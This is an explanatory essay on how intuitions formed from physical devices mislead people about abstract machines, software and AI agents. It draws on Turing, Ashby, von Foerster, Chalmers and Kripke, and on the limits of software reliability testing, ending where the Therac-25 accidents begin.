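# Can people's intuitions about machines keep up with software, institutions and AI?

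## What do people assume when they call something a machine?

Intuitions about machines are quick judgements, drawn from past experience rather than deliberate reasoning, about what a machine is and how it will behave. Most people form them from physical devices such as bicycles, clocks, kettles and cars, then apply them to very different systems, including software, institutions and, most recently, AI agents. Institutions are arrangements of rules and roles, such as courts, firms and ministries, that outlive their members. People talk about them as machinery when they mention the wheels of justice or the levers of government. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and left to pursue a task over many steps. It has some autonomy, meaning that it chooses some of those steps without a person's direction.

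Anyone who deals with such a system also has a mental model of it, a simplified internal picture they use to predict and explain what it does. A driver's model of a car may include little more than the idea that pressing the pedal makes it go faster, which is enough for most journeys. Problems start when people apply a model of one kind of system to a different kind.

The mathematician Alan Turing wrote *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) when digital computers were only a few years old. In it he answered people who granted that machines might do a good deal but insisted that no machine would ever do some further thing, such as be kind, have initiative, make mistakes, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. They usually offered no support for this, and Turing guessed that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines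 in his life. They are ugly, each serves one narrow purpose and is useless when that purpose changes slightly, and none shows much variety in its behaviour, so he concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing called this scientific induction and thought that people perform it largely unconsciously, as a burnt child does who avoids the fire. It can mislead when the sample is too narrow, and he gave the example of most English children, who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

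According to Turing, the sample of machines people had seen was narrow in storage capacity. He measured a machine's possible variety by its number of states, where a state is everything about a system's present condition that affects what it does next. A wheel that clicks between three positions has three states, while the computer then working at Manchester had about 2 to the power 165,000. Someone who has seen only machines like the wheel has learned little about machines like the computer. Turing recalled that a few years earlier, people who heard what a digital computer could do, but not how it was built, had often refused to believe it.

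Turing presented this as a conjecture. He surveyed nobody, and his paper opens by calling it absurd to settle the meaning of "machine" with a Gallup poll. Still, the conjecture leads to a hopeful prediction that if people misjudge machines because they have seen a poor sample of them, seeing a better sample should correct the error.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a reason to doubt that better examples of machines would correct people's intuitions. In *Are People Machines?*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he wrote that the word "machine" was "getting to be out of date". For centuries "mechanical" had made people think of pulleys, levers, locomotives and typewriters, and their first intuitions about computers came from the machines of the 1940s, which had only thousands of parts. By the time he wrote, computers had millions of parts and researchers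 were building machines with billions, but people went on using the old words "as though there had been no change at all". People already had much better examples to draw on by then and, if Minsky was right, their intuitions had not caught up.

### The physical-object conception

Engineers had by then long since defined the older kind of machine. Franz Reuleaux (1829–1905), a German engineer and one of the founders of modern kinematics, the study of how mechanisms move, set out a general theory of machines in *The Kinematics of Machinery*, which appeared in English in 1876. The textbook chapter *Machines and the Control of Work* gives his definition of a machine as a "combination of resistant bodies" arranged to compel the mechanical forces of nature to do work "accompanied by certain determinate motions".

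Each phrase excludes something. Resistant bodies are parts stiff enough to keep their shape under load, so a machine consists of lumps of matter, and lumps of matter have places and edges and can break. Determinate motions are motions that the arrangement of the parts fixes in advance. A bicycle's pedals can travel in a circle and nowhere else, and the chain turns that circle into the turning of the back wheel. The forces of nature supply the push, here through the rider's legs; the machine only channels it. Nothing in the definition leaves room for a machine that picks its next motion, or for one that consists of rules and has no particular body. (Whether anything could be a machine in that second sense is a question that mathematicians took up in the twentieth century.)

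We can use the term "physical-object conception" for the habit of reasoning about every machine as a bounded physical device of this sort. The conception consists of eight assumptions.

- Location: the machine is in one place at a time. Whoever wants to mend a bicycle, or confiscate it, goes to where it is.
- Boundary: the machine has an edge, and it is plain what lies inside. The frame, wheels and chain belong to the bicycle, and the road and the rider do not.
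- Identity: a machine remains the same individual over time, and a copy of it is another thing. Two clocks from one factory may be alike to the last screw, yet dropping one leaves the other ticking.
- Fixed purpose: a machine does the job that its maker built it for. A clock tells the time, and someone who wants the accounts added up needs a different machine.
- Continuity: small changes have small effects. A clockmaker who lengthens a pendulum by the width of a hair makes the clock lose a few seconds a day; it does not start to run backwards.
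- Failure by damage: a machine goes wrong because a part has worn out, snapped or come loose. If every part is sound, the machine does what it should, and the remedy for a fault is a repair.
- Passivity: a machine acts only when someone operates it. The bicycle leans against the wall until somebody rides it, and even a clock runs only as long as somebody winds it.
- Inspectability: someone who opens the machine and looks at its parts can find out how it works and why it has stopped.

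These eight assumptions are a synthesis that lets us ask the same questions about software, institutions and AI systems. They are not based on a survey. Some have clear precedents. Turing described an observer of machines who concludes from experience that they have fixed purposes. Passivity is close to a remark Ada Lovelace made in 1842 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished. Turing quotes her as saying that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Failure by damage matches what Turing called "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. He distinguished these from "errors of conclusion", such as typing out a false equation, and saw no reason why a machine in perfect order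 could not make errors of conclusion.

The list leaves out the familiar reassurance that you can always switch a machine off, because it follows from two of the items, location and passivity. A person knows where to go to switch the machine off, and nothing further will happen once they stop operating it or cut off what drives it. Both assumptions have to hold, because a machine in no particular place has no obvious switch, and one that takes steps of its own may have set other things going before anybody reaches the switch.

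Even some physical devices are exceptions to the eight assumptions. A brake cable can fray for months with little effect and then snap, which violates continuity. If an owner replaces a bicycle's frame, then its wheels, then everything else, it is unclear whether it is still the same bicycle. A thermostat turns the heating on while the household is asleep. People tolerate these exceptions because the assumptions are nearly always right about ordinary devices. That reliability makes the assumptions dangerous when people apply them to other things.

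### Why the assumptions come easily

Part of the physical-object conception may come before any experience of machines. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues studied what infants expect of objects by timing how long they look at events, reasoning that infants look longer at what they did not expect. In a 1992 experiment, infants about two and a half months old watched a ball roll behind a screen towards a barrier. When the experimenters removed the screen, the infants looked longer if the ball lay on the far side, as though it had passed through the barrier. Spelke drew three principles from many such studies: infants expect objects to hold together and move as bounded wholes (cohesion), to travel along unbroken paths (continuity), and to affect one another only when they touch (contact).

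Cohesion is nearly the same as the assumption of boundary. Continuity in Spelke's sense concerns paths through space, not the size of effects, so it corresponds to the assumptions of location and identity. An object that cannot jump from place to place is always somewhere, and its path shows that it is the same object as before. Contact supports passivity, since a thing that nothing touches should stay as it is. These parallels are suggestive, but infants' expectations about balls are far removed from adults' assumptions about computers, and some psychologists doubt how much looking times reveal about what infants know. Infants' expectations also don't explain the whole list, since babies don't expect a clock to have a fixed purpose or a fault to mean a broken part. Turing's induction from familiar machines remains a more plausible source of those assumptions.

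Feeling that they already understand machines gives adults another reason not to question their assumptions. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this feeling the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, including a can opener and a zip. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Across several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms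 more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals, so general boastfulness does not explain the effect.

Later experiments confirm the fall in ratings but complicate the reason for it. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings of the explained device fell by an amount very unlikely to be due to chance (t(239) = −4.62), though this statistic does not give the size of the fall in points. Two further experiments, with 327 and 264 participants, added a comparison group that explained nothing. In all three experiments, people also lowered their ratings for things they had not explained. For example, after struggling to explain a zip, they claimed to know less about how snow forms. The usual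 account, that explaining a zip shows people the particular gaps in their knowledge of zips, therefore cannot be complete. People seem to gain a more general sense of their own ignorance.

Some of the fall may come from the measuring itself. People tend to give higher answers the first time they rate something, and they can take a request to rate it again as a hint that their first answer was too high. Julianne Wilson, a psychologist at Lehigh University, notes that ratings in the comparison groups of Meyers and colleagues also fell, though less than among people who had to explain something. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson also considers regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the average on a second try. Regression alone should not lower a whole group's average, though, because it pulls low ratings up as well as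 high ones down. In her own experiments, ratings fell even further for devices people had not explained than for those they had, and part of the drop was still there a week later. The illusion therefore looks real, but the fall in any one experiment is a poor measure of its size.

The most likely reason people overestimate how well they understand devices is that they misread the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that people asked about mechanism answer an easier question about use. For example, people who ask "How does this work?" of a wireless speaker usually want to know which button pairs it with the phone, not to hear about radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) had earlier found, in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, that people rated their understanding more accurately when told to consider mechanism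 and not use. If much of the illusion is a misunderstanding of the question, it would be easier to correct. But outside the laboratory, where nobody clarifies the question, people would still mistake being able to operate a device for knowing how it works.

People more easily overestimate how well they understand a machine when they can see its parts. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that they mistake seeing a mechanism for understanding it. If so, a machine can seem open to inspection even to people who have never inspected one. Many people who learned to ride a bicycle but now seldom or never do still see bicycles all the time, yet when they try to draw one they loop the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Regular cyclists rarely make that mistake. By the same reasoning, the illusion should be weaker for a computer, whose working parts are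 hidden, so people may not overrate their understanding of software as much as their understanding of zips. But researchers have also found that people overestimate how well they understand political policies and economic questions, which have no visible parts. This may be partly because they have ready access to other people's knowledge, since people rate their own understanding higher when they believe that experts understand the matter or that the answer is easy to look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get.

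### Two ways to go wrong

Intuition can lead people to misjudge an unfamiliar system by treating it as a thing or as a person. Someone treats an AI agent as a thing when they assume that closing its window has stopped its work, and as a person when they accept its apology and assume that it will now take more care, as a chastened colleague would. People make both errors with institutions too. A citizen may expect a tax office to give the same answer to the same form every time, like a vending machine, and the next day complain that the office "knew" something that one clerk knew and another did not. People readily treat systems as people, and even quite simple computers can prompt them to behave socially.

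Spelke's research suggests why people would tend to make these two errors in particular. She and Katherine Kinzler later argued that infants have a separate set of expectations for agents, or beings that act towards goals, and do not assume that agents must touch to affect each other. If adults keep some of that division, they will tend to treat a new kind of system as either an object or an agent. Correcting one error could then produce the other. For example, a person who has just learned that a chatbot is not a friend may decide that it must be a simple tool, like a hammer.

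## Can a machine be something other than a physical object?

Reuleaux's definition requires stiff bodies, so on his account a machine must be a physical object. Twentieth-century mathematicians and engineers developed another conception, in which a machine is a pattern of changes and its material doesn't matter. An abstract machine in this sense consists only of states, inputs, outputs and rules of change.

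Turing used the term "abstract machine" while answering the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. He noted that people in philosophical discussions like to ignore errors of functioning, the faults that make a machine depart from its design. They are then discussing abstract machines, which are "mathematical fictions rather than physical objects" and by definition cannot malfunction. An abstract machine can still make an error of conclusion, but only if someone attaches a meaning to its output. Turing imagined a machine that does nothing but type "0 = 1" repeatedly. It follows its rules perfectly, and its output is a mistake only when a reader interprets the marks as arithmetic.

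Turing admitted that, strictly speaking, no real machine jumps from one definite state to another, because everything moves continuously. A light switch passes through positions between off and on, but nobody who wants light needs to consider them. Turing likewise ignored the in-between positions of his example machine, a three-position wheel that clicks round once a second unless someone stops it with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in one of the positions. Two short tables describe this behaviour. One gives the next position for each present position and lever setting, and the other gives the positions in which the lamp lights. Neither table includes the wheel's size or what it is made of. Turing also concluded that electricity has no theoretical importance, because Babbage's Analytical Engine, which would have run on wheels and cards, could have done whatever an electronic computer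 does, given enough storage and time.

### Ashby's definition

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made this way of thinking into a general theory. He worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) wrote that cybernetics deals with "not things but ways of behaving". He wanted to get rid of the vague intuitions that people form by using simple devices like bicycles and alarm clocks.

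Ashby called a machine determinate if it behaves like a closed, single-valued transformation. A transformation is a list of items and what each one turns into. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives the example of a code that changes every letter to the next in the alphabet, so that CAT becomes DBU. The list is single-valued if each item turns into exactly one item, and closed if every item turns into something on the list, so the process can always continue. For a machine, the items are its states, so each state determines the next. A state is any well-defined condition that an observer can recognise if it happens again.

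Most machines also respond to what people do to them. A machine with a three-way switch has three such lists, one for each setting, and Ashby called the setting the machine's input. If s is the present state and x the present input, the next state is s′ = f(s, x), where f is the whole set of lists. The formula does not refer to matter, and Ashby said that "the materiality is irrelevant". His examples of determinate machines include a clock, a growing culture of bacteria and the courtship of the three-spined stickleback, in which each fish's move sets off its partner's next one.

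Ashby's definition also changes where a machine's boundary lies. He described an experimenter who pulls a 40-centimetre pendulum 30 degrees to one side, lets it go and notes its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30 degrees, 10 degrees and then 24 degrees on the other side. To check the second step, the experimenter holds the pendulum at 10 degrees and releases it, and the next reading is 3 degrees. The same state has led to two different successors, so the pendulum seems not to be a machine. But the experimenter recorded only the angle. Once the state includes the pendulum's speed, each state has one successor again. Ashby concluded that a system is a list of variables chosen by an investigator, rather than the object on the bench, which has endless other properties such as temperature, chemical impurities and a film of moisture. He wrote that "it is we who decide" what to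 accept as machine-like.

Some people in the field still defined a machine as a physical object. The dictionary entry *Machine*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, sets Ashby's definition beside one by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, for whom a machine is "a unity in the physical space". Ashby took his subject to be all possible machines, whether or not anyone had built them. He compared it to geometry, which began as the study of shapes that people could draw or carve and came to include many that nobody can.

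### One machine built three ways

A coin-operated turnstile is a good example because its table is short. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push on the arm.

| Present state | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Coin | Unlocked | Nobody passes |
| Locked | Push | Locked | Nobody passes |
| Unlocked | Coin | Unlocked | Nobody passes |
| Unlocked | Push | Locked | One person passes |

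These four rows are the abstract machine. Any physical or social arrangement that carries them out is a realisation of it.

A mechanic can build the table out of gears. The coin's weight tips a lever, which lifts a catch out of a toothed wheel. The arm can then turn once before the catch drops back. The position of the catch is the state. A programmer can do the same job with one stored digit, 0 for locked and 1 for unlocked. A coin sets the digit to 1, and a push while it is 1 releases the arm and resets the digit to 0. Or the owner can hang a rope across the path and hire a clerk, with the four rows in a rulebook and a card that reads LOCKED on one side and UNLOCKED on the other. The clerk looks at the card, finds the row for what has just happened, and follows it. The state is on the card, so a colleague can take over at any moment without asking what happened before. In Turing's day "computer"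 could still mean a person who did calculations, and he described such a person much like this clerk, as following a book of fixed rules with "no authority to deviate from them in any detail".

All three realisations give the same outputs for the same sequence of coins and pushes, and whatever follows from the table is true of all of them. For example, if the turnstile starts locked, the number of people who have passed can never exceed the number of coins, because every passage locks it again and only a coin unlocks it. The table also has a flaw: a coin does nothing to a turnstile that is already unlocked, so a mother who drops in two coins, one for herself and one for her child, gets only one passage. As with many software bugs, the fault is in the rules the machine follows, so the owner won't find a worn part that causes it, and replacing the gears with a computer or a clerk that follows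 the same table won't fix it.

The realisations differ in speed, cost and how they fail. The program changes its digit in less than a millionth of a second, while the catch takes a noticeable moment and the clerk takes several seconds. A second iron turnstile costs about as much as the first, and a second clerk needs a second salary. A second copy of the program costs almost nothing, though it still needs a gate to control. The catch can wear down, a bent coin can jam the slot, and a power cut stops the program. The clerk may fall asleep, take a bribe or wave a friend through. The table leaves out all of these differences, as well as events such as a visitor climbing over the arm.

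Several of the eight assumptions therefore hold for the realisation but not for the abstract machine. The catch, the digit and the card each have a location and can be damaged, while the four rows have no location and cannot wear out. A realisation can also change purpose. Turing showed that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine of this kind once someone supplies the table, which is why he called such computers universal. The computer that runs the turnstile can later be used to run something else.

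### Predicting a machine from outside

Someone who has the table and knows the present state can predict everything the turnstile will do for any series of coins and pushes. Turing thought such machines easier to predict than the rest of nature, where the displacement of one electron might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. In an idealised machine with separate states, such small differences do not build up. But most people who deal with a machine know neither its table nor its state, and see only what goes in and what comes out.

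The physicist Heinz von Foerster (2003), in *Molecular Ethology, An Immodest Proposal for Semantic Clarification*, divided machines according to how they look to such an observer. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. If it adds 2, it will always turn 5 into 7. The output of a non-trivial machine also depends on its internal state, which each operation can change, so the same input may give a different output next time. The turnstile is non-trivial by this definition. Someone who did not see whether the last visitor paid cannot tell whether a push will open it.

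The number of possible tables grows very quickly once a machine has internal states. Take a box with two buttons and two lights, where each press turns on one light. Without internal states, its table assigns one of two lights to each of two buttons, so there are 2² = 4 possible tables. Pressing each button once is enough to find out which is the right one. Now give the box four internal states. Its table needs a row for every combination of button and state, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 rows. Each row contains one of two lights and one of four next states, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 ways to fill it. The number of possible tables is then

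(4 × 2)^(2 × 4) = 8⁸ = 16,777,216.

Von Foerster counted the two columns separately, finding 256 ways to fill in the outputs and 65,536 ways to fill in the next states, and these multiply to the same total. If the box has four possible inputs and 16 states, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to fill in the outputs alone. (Ashby's law of requisite variety, on what a controller needs in order to keep control, rests on counting possibilities in a similar way.)

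Many of the 16,777,216 tables describe boxes that nobody could tell apart from outside. There are 24 ways to number four states, and renumbering them changes the table but not the behaviour. In 262,144 of the tables the light depends only on the button, so the box acts exactly like one of the four stateless boxes, however its state changes. That still leaves hundreds of thousands of different behaviours. Testing the box makes it harder to tell which one it has, because a press may change the state and prevent the observer from repeating the test under the same conditions.

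Ashby built a box like this. In a lecture in honour of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, von Foerster recalled that it had four inputs, four outputs and four states, and that Ashby told his graduate students to find out by morning how it worked. They were still there at six o'clock, "pale and green", and Ashby later told them that there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities. That number looks wrong, because the same count for four inputs, four outputs and four states gives 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Stuart Umpleby, another cybernetician, remembered the box differently, as an aluminium one with two switches and two lights. In his version, which *Anecdotes* (2013) reproduces, Ashby himself had spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to work it out.

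Von Foerster believed that analysing even a fairly simple non-trivial machine would take longer than the age of the universe. His argument assumes that the observer tests the possible tables one by one, but a single press can rule out millions of them. The box with two buttons has 16,777,216 (2²⁴) possible tables, so 24 presses would be enough if each eliminated half of the remaining tables. Presses on a real box are unlikely to do this every time, but a student with a computer who knew that the box had four states could probably make good progress.

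More fundamentally, observers usually do not know how many states a box has. A box may behave simply for a thousand presses and do something new on the next one because its states count the presses. However long observers watch, the box could still be counting to a higher number. Some presses may also prevent the box from ever returning to certain states, so observers can no longer test them.

A machine can be unpredictable from the outside even when it has no hidden state. Turing set up a program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to use its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. He did not say whether the program kept a record of earlier questions. If it kept none, it had one fixed answer for each number, which made it a trivial machine by von Foerster's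 definition, but it was still unpredictable in practice. Trying all 10¹⁶ numbers at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years. Turing did not report that anyone took up the challenge, so his program illustrates the point but does not prove it.

Knowing how a machine is built makes it much easier to work out what it does. *Enigmatic mechanisms in defense of the capability to have new ideas* shows that von Foerster's non-trivial machine has the same structure as the Enigma, the German cipher machine whose wheels moved with each keystroke so that repeating a letter usually gave a different result. Codebreakers, including Turing, read Enigma messages during the Second World War, helped by knowing how the wheels were wired and often being able to guess part of the text. But *Mind and Machine* argues that joining trivial machines together can produce a non-trivial one, so someone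 could understand every component and still not foresee what the whole will do.

### Does everything realise every machine?

If the material doesn't matter, perhaps any object at all could be a turnstile. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system realises every finite-state automaton (an abstract machine with a limited number of states), at least when the automaton has no inputs. John Searle similarly suggested in 1990 that the wall behind him was running a word processor. If they are right, we learn nothing about an object by calling it a realisation of a machine.

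Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains Putnam's argument with a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside radiation constantly alters the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. We can label its conditions during the seven successive minutes s₁ to s₇ and take an abstract machine that alternates between two states, A and B. If A stands for "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B for "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine's table requires. With a different grouping, the same seven minutes will fit the table of any other machine without inputs.

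Some critics object that these groupings are unnatural. Chalmers thinks it is hard to say objectively what makes a grouping natural, so he objects instead that Putnam has matched only one run of the machine. If state A leads to state B in a table, a system realises that table only if it would go from A to B however it got to A. The rock fails this test because slightly different weather at 12:03 might have put it in a condition that belongs to neither group. The system must also satisfy every row of the table, including those that never came up. A locked turnstile and a gate welded shut behave identically all night if nobody comes, but only the turnstile would have opened for a coin.

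Chalmers then admits that a slightly more complicated object can pass this test too, if it contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of conditions, and a dial is any part that stays in whichever of its many positions someone puts it. With the dial in position 1, the successive clock conditions can stand for the states that the abstract machine actually goes through. Position 2 can cover a run starting from a state that has not yet come up, and so on until every state has a counterpart. Every transition then holds reliably, even those that never occur. Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain a dial, because even marks on a rock will do, so Putnam was nearly right about machines without inputs.

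Chalmers's eventual solution relies on abstract machines with more internal structure, called combinatorial-state automata. Logos con carne's *Causal Topology* (2019) explains that the states, inputs and outputs of these machines each have several components. To implement one, a physical system has to match the way the components affect one another, which is much harder than matching a sequence of overall states. The turnstile avoids the problem more simply because its inputs and outputs are real coins and people, so relabelling a rock's conditions cannot make the rock a turnstile.

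The dispute continued after Chalmers's paper. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that, over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given run of an automaton. He thinks this is enough to challenge the idea that running the right program produces a mind. What might have happened may be irrelevant to what someone feels now, but it matters a great deal to anyone who buys a machine. For example, a fire alarm that has been silent all year is worth having only if it would have rung in a fire.

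Chalmers's requirement also does not guarantee that each object realises only one machine. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that existing theories of realisation allow a single system to realise several complex automata at once. For example, two different descriptions can be correct for the same simple circuit. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high means yes, the output is yes only when both inputs are yes. If high means no, the output is yes when either input is yes.

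### What a broken machine was meant to do

Real turnstiles also rust. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that people treat a machine as a symbol of its own movements. They look at the gears and feel that everything the machine will do is already there, forgetting that the parts might bend, break off or melt. Reuleaux's "determinate motions" are likewise fixed by the parts only as long as the parts keep their shape.

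Saul Kripke developed the point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He argued that a machine's parts alone don't determine which rule it is following, because a real machine has a limited life and may malfunction, and what counts as a malfunction depends on what its designer intended. Suppose a turnstile with a missing tooth lets someone through without a coin on every hundredth push. It may be a faulty realisation of the four-row table or, if a museum ordered it to let some visitors in free, a perfect realisation of a longer table whose extra states count the pushes. The faulty turnstile and the museum's could be physically identical, including the missing tooth. Chalmers's requirement does not distinguish them, because they would respond in the same way to every possible series of coins and pushes.

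One reply is that a machine is meant to do whatever it would do if none of its parts had failed. But this assumes we already know what counts as a failure, and in the museum's turnstile the missing tooth is not one. Turing's definition of an error of functioning also depends on knowing the design, since the machine must behave "otherwise than it was designed to do". To find out what the design was, people look beyond the machine to drawings, contracts or the price on the sign. Kripke thought even these leave room for doubt, because any finite set of instructions, or of thoughts in the designer's head, fits more than one rule. This doubt is seldom a practical problem for turnstiles, because the owner can usually ask the manufacturer.

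Ashby avoids the question because his definition covers only what a system does, not what it is for. When the tooth breaks off, the turnstile follows a different table and so becomes a different machine. This definition works well for sticklebacks, which have no designer, but not for a turnstile that keeps out a visitor who has paid. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, takes nearly the opposite view. He holds that a machine, whether abstract or physical, is "a product of definition", and that organisms are machines only metaphorically because nobody specified them. On his view, a machine always has a specification that it can fail to meet.

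Engineers need the table both to describe what the turnstile does and to specify what it should do. When a visitor complains about a lost coin, the turnstile may have departed from its table, or it may have followed a bad table exactly. If nobody has kept a record of the intended table, engineers may not be able to tell which happened by taking the turnstile apart.

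## Which assumptions about machines fail for software?

Four of the eight assumptions in the physical-object conception fit software least well: continuity, failure by damage, identity and inspectability. Engineers have relied on these assumptions when building safety equipment, sometimes with fatal results.

### Small changes, large effects

A small mistake in a clock's pendulum has a small effect, but a one-character mistake in software can reverse what a program does. Suppose a bank's program charges a £20 fee whenever an account's balance is less than zero. If a programmer types > (greater than) instead of < (less than), the bank charges every customer who is in credit and nobody who is overdrawn.

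*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains that the reason is mathematical. David Parnas, a computer scientist, had just resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for its planned shield against nuclear missiles, because he believed that nobody could make the software trustworthy. He wrote that traditional engineering deals mostly with analog systems, which continuous functions describe well. In such a system, small changes in input always cause small changes in output, so there are "no hidden surprises". For example, someone who knows how loud a radio is at two volume settings can work out roughly how loud it will be at any setting in between (Wordyard, 2007). Nothing guarantees this in a digital system, which jumps between separate states, so a program that gives the right answers for 2 and 4 may give a wildly wrong one for 3.

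Engineers had built digital devices before computers, but those had so few states that it was possible to test every one. Computer hardware has an enormous number of states, but it consists largely of many copies of a few small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Software seldom has this repetition. Parnas thought the difference was fundamental and that no improvement in technology would remove it. (Edsger Dijkstra, another pioneer of software engineering, later gave it as one reason for calling computers a radical novelty.)

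Most programs are more predictable than this may suggest. The same code usually handles neighbouring inputs, so a tester of the bank's program would try balances of one penny below zero, zero and one penny above, and would reasonably expect other balances to behave like these. But testers can only do this for the boundaries they know about, and a programming error may have created another. According to Parnas, usable software exists because programming is a trial-and-error craft. Companies release a program when new errors turn up slowly enough to satisfy management, and users learn to avoid the errors that remain.

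### Faults without damage

Software doesn't wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli contrast it with hardware, which fails when a part wears out or breaks, or when something in its surroundings, such as an electromagnetic field, disrupts it. A software fault is a design mistake that is present from the first day. It seems to cause failures at random only because the inputs arrive more or less at random. A program that fails after ten years without trouble has probably received a combination of inputs that it had never received before.

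Some software appears to decay, but the fault was in its design from the start. A program that keeps reserving memory and never releases it gets slower until someone restarts it, and many programs that stored years as two digits worked for decades and then failed in 2000.

A new copy of the program would not help, because it would contain the same mistake. Copies of software are exact and cost almost nothing to make, which undermines the assumption of identity. Unlike two clocks from one factory, two copies of a program will both fail on the same input if they are in the same state. A programmer who corrects one copy can send the correction to all the others, but exact copying also makes spares less useful as a safeguard. A spare tyre works because two tyres rarely burst together. A second computer running the same program protects against a burnt-out chip but not against a mistake in the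 program.

Engineers have tried to get round this by having separate teams write different programs to the same specification and using the majority's answer. Butler and Finelli show why this is attractive. If three programs each fail independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by having people write 27 versions of one program and running them all on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Programmers who have never met can find the same part of a problem confusing, whereas tyres burst separately because they are physically separate. Several versions may still be safer than one, but we can't work out how much safer just by multiplying their failure rates.

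People who expect machines to fail only when damaged are likely to trust a computer if nobody can find anything broken in it. English courts did this when they convicted sub-postmasters on evidence from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system.

### How long would a test have to run?

If nobody can foresee every fault, an obvious alternative is to run the program for a long time and see whether it fails. Suppose it fails at a constant average rate of r times an hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−rT), which shrinks as T grows. To be 99% confident that the true rate is below r, testers need a run so long that a program failing at rate r would have only a 1% chance of getting through it. Setting e^(−rT) = 0.01 gives

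T = ln(100)/r ≈ 4.6/r.

Regulators have traditionally asked that life-critical systems, such as the flight controls of an airliner, fail with a probability of between one in ten million and one in a billion on a journey of one to ten hours. The formula gives these testing times, all without a single failure:

| Rate to be shown | Testing time with one copy | With 10,000 copies at once |
|---|---|---|
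| 1 failure in 10,000 hours | about 5 years | about 5 hours |
| 1 failure in 10 million hours | about 5,250 years | about 6 months |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | about 525,000 years | about 53 years |

Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would expect to wait for the first failure. For a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, the wait was 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000. They added that testers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such a system. More copies also help only if each receives its own realistic inputs, because identical copies given the same inputs in the same state repeat the same test.

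Correcting a fault produces a new program, and because even a small change to software can greatly change its behavior, the old program's good record guarantees nothing about the new one. Some statisticians have still tried to use the earlier record by measuring how quickly the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults and assuming that the trend will continue. Butler and Finelli applied this method to an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six measurements. On that trend, the programmers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions at ten inputs a second, and finding the last fault would have taken about 340,000 years.

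Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, specialists in software reliability, reached much the same conclusion in 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that a 2010 part of IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, also accepts that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

A program may be perfect, but testing alone can't show that it is. Testing takes much less time for programs that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected testing time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. Flight controls may receive ten inputs a second in normal use, so testing them at that rate saves no time.

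### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a Canadian machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that keep the beam off unless the equipment is in a safe position. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software for safety. One programmer developed that software over several years from the code for an even older machine, the Therac-6, and AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20.

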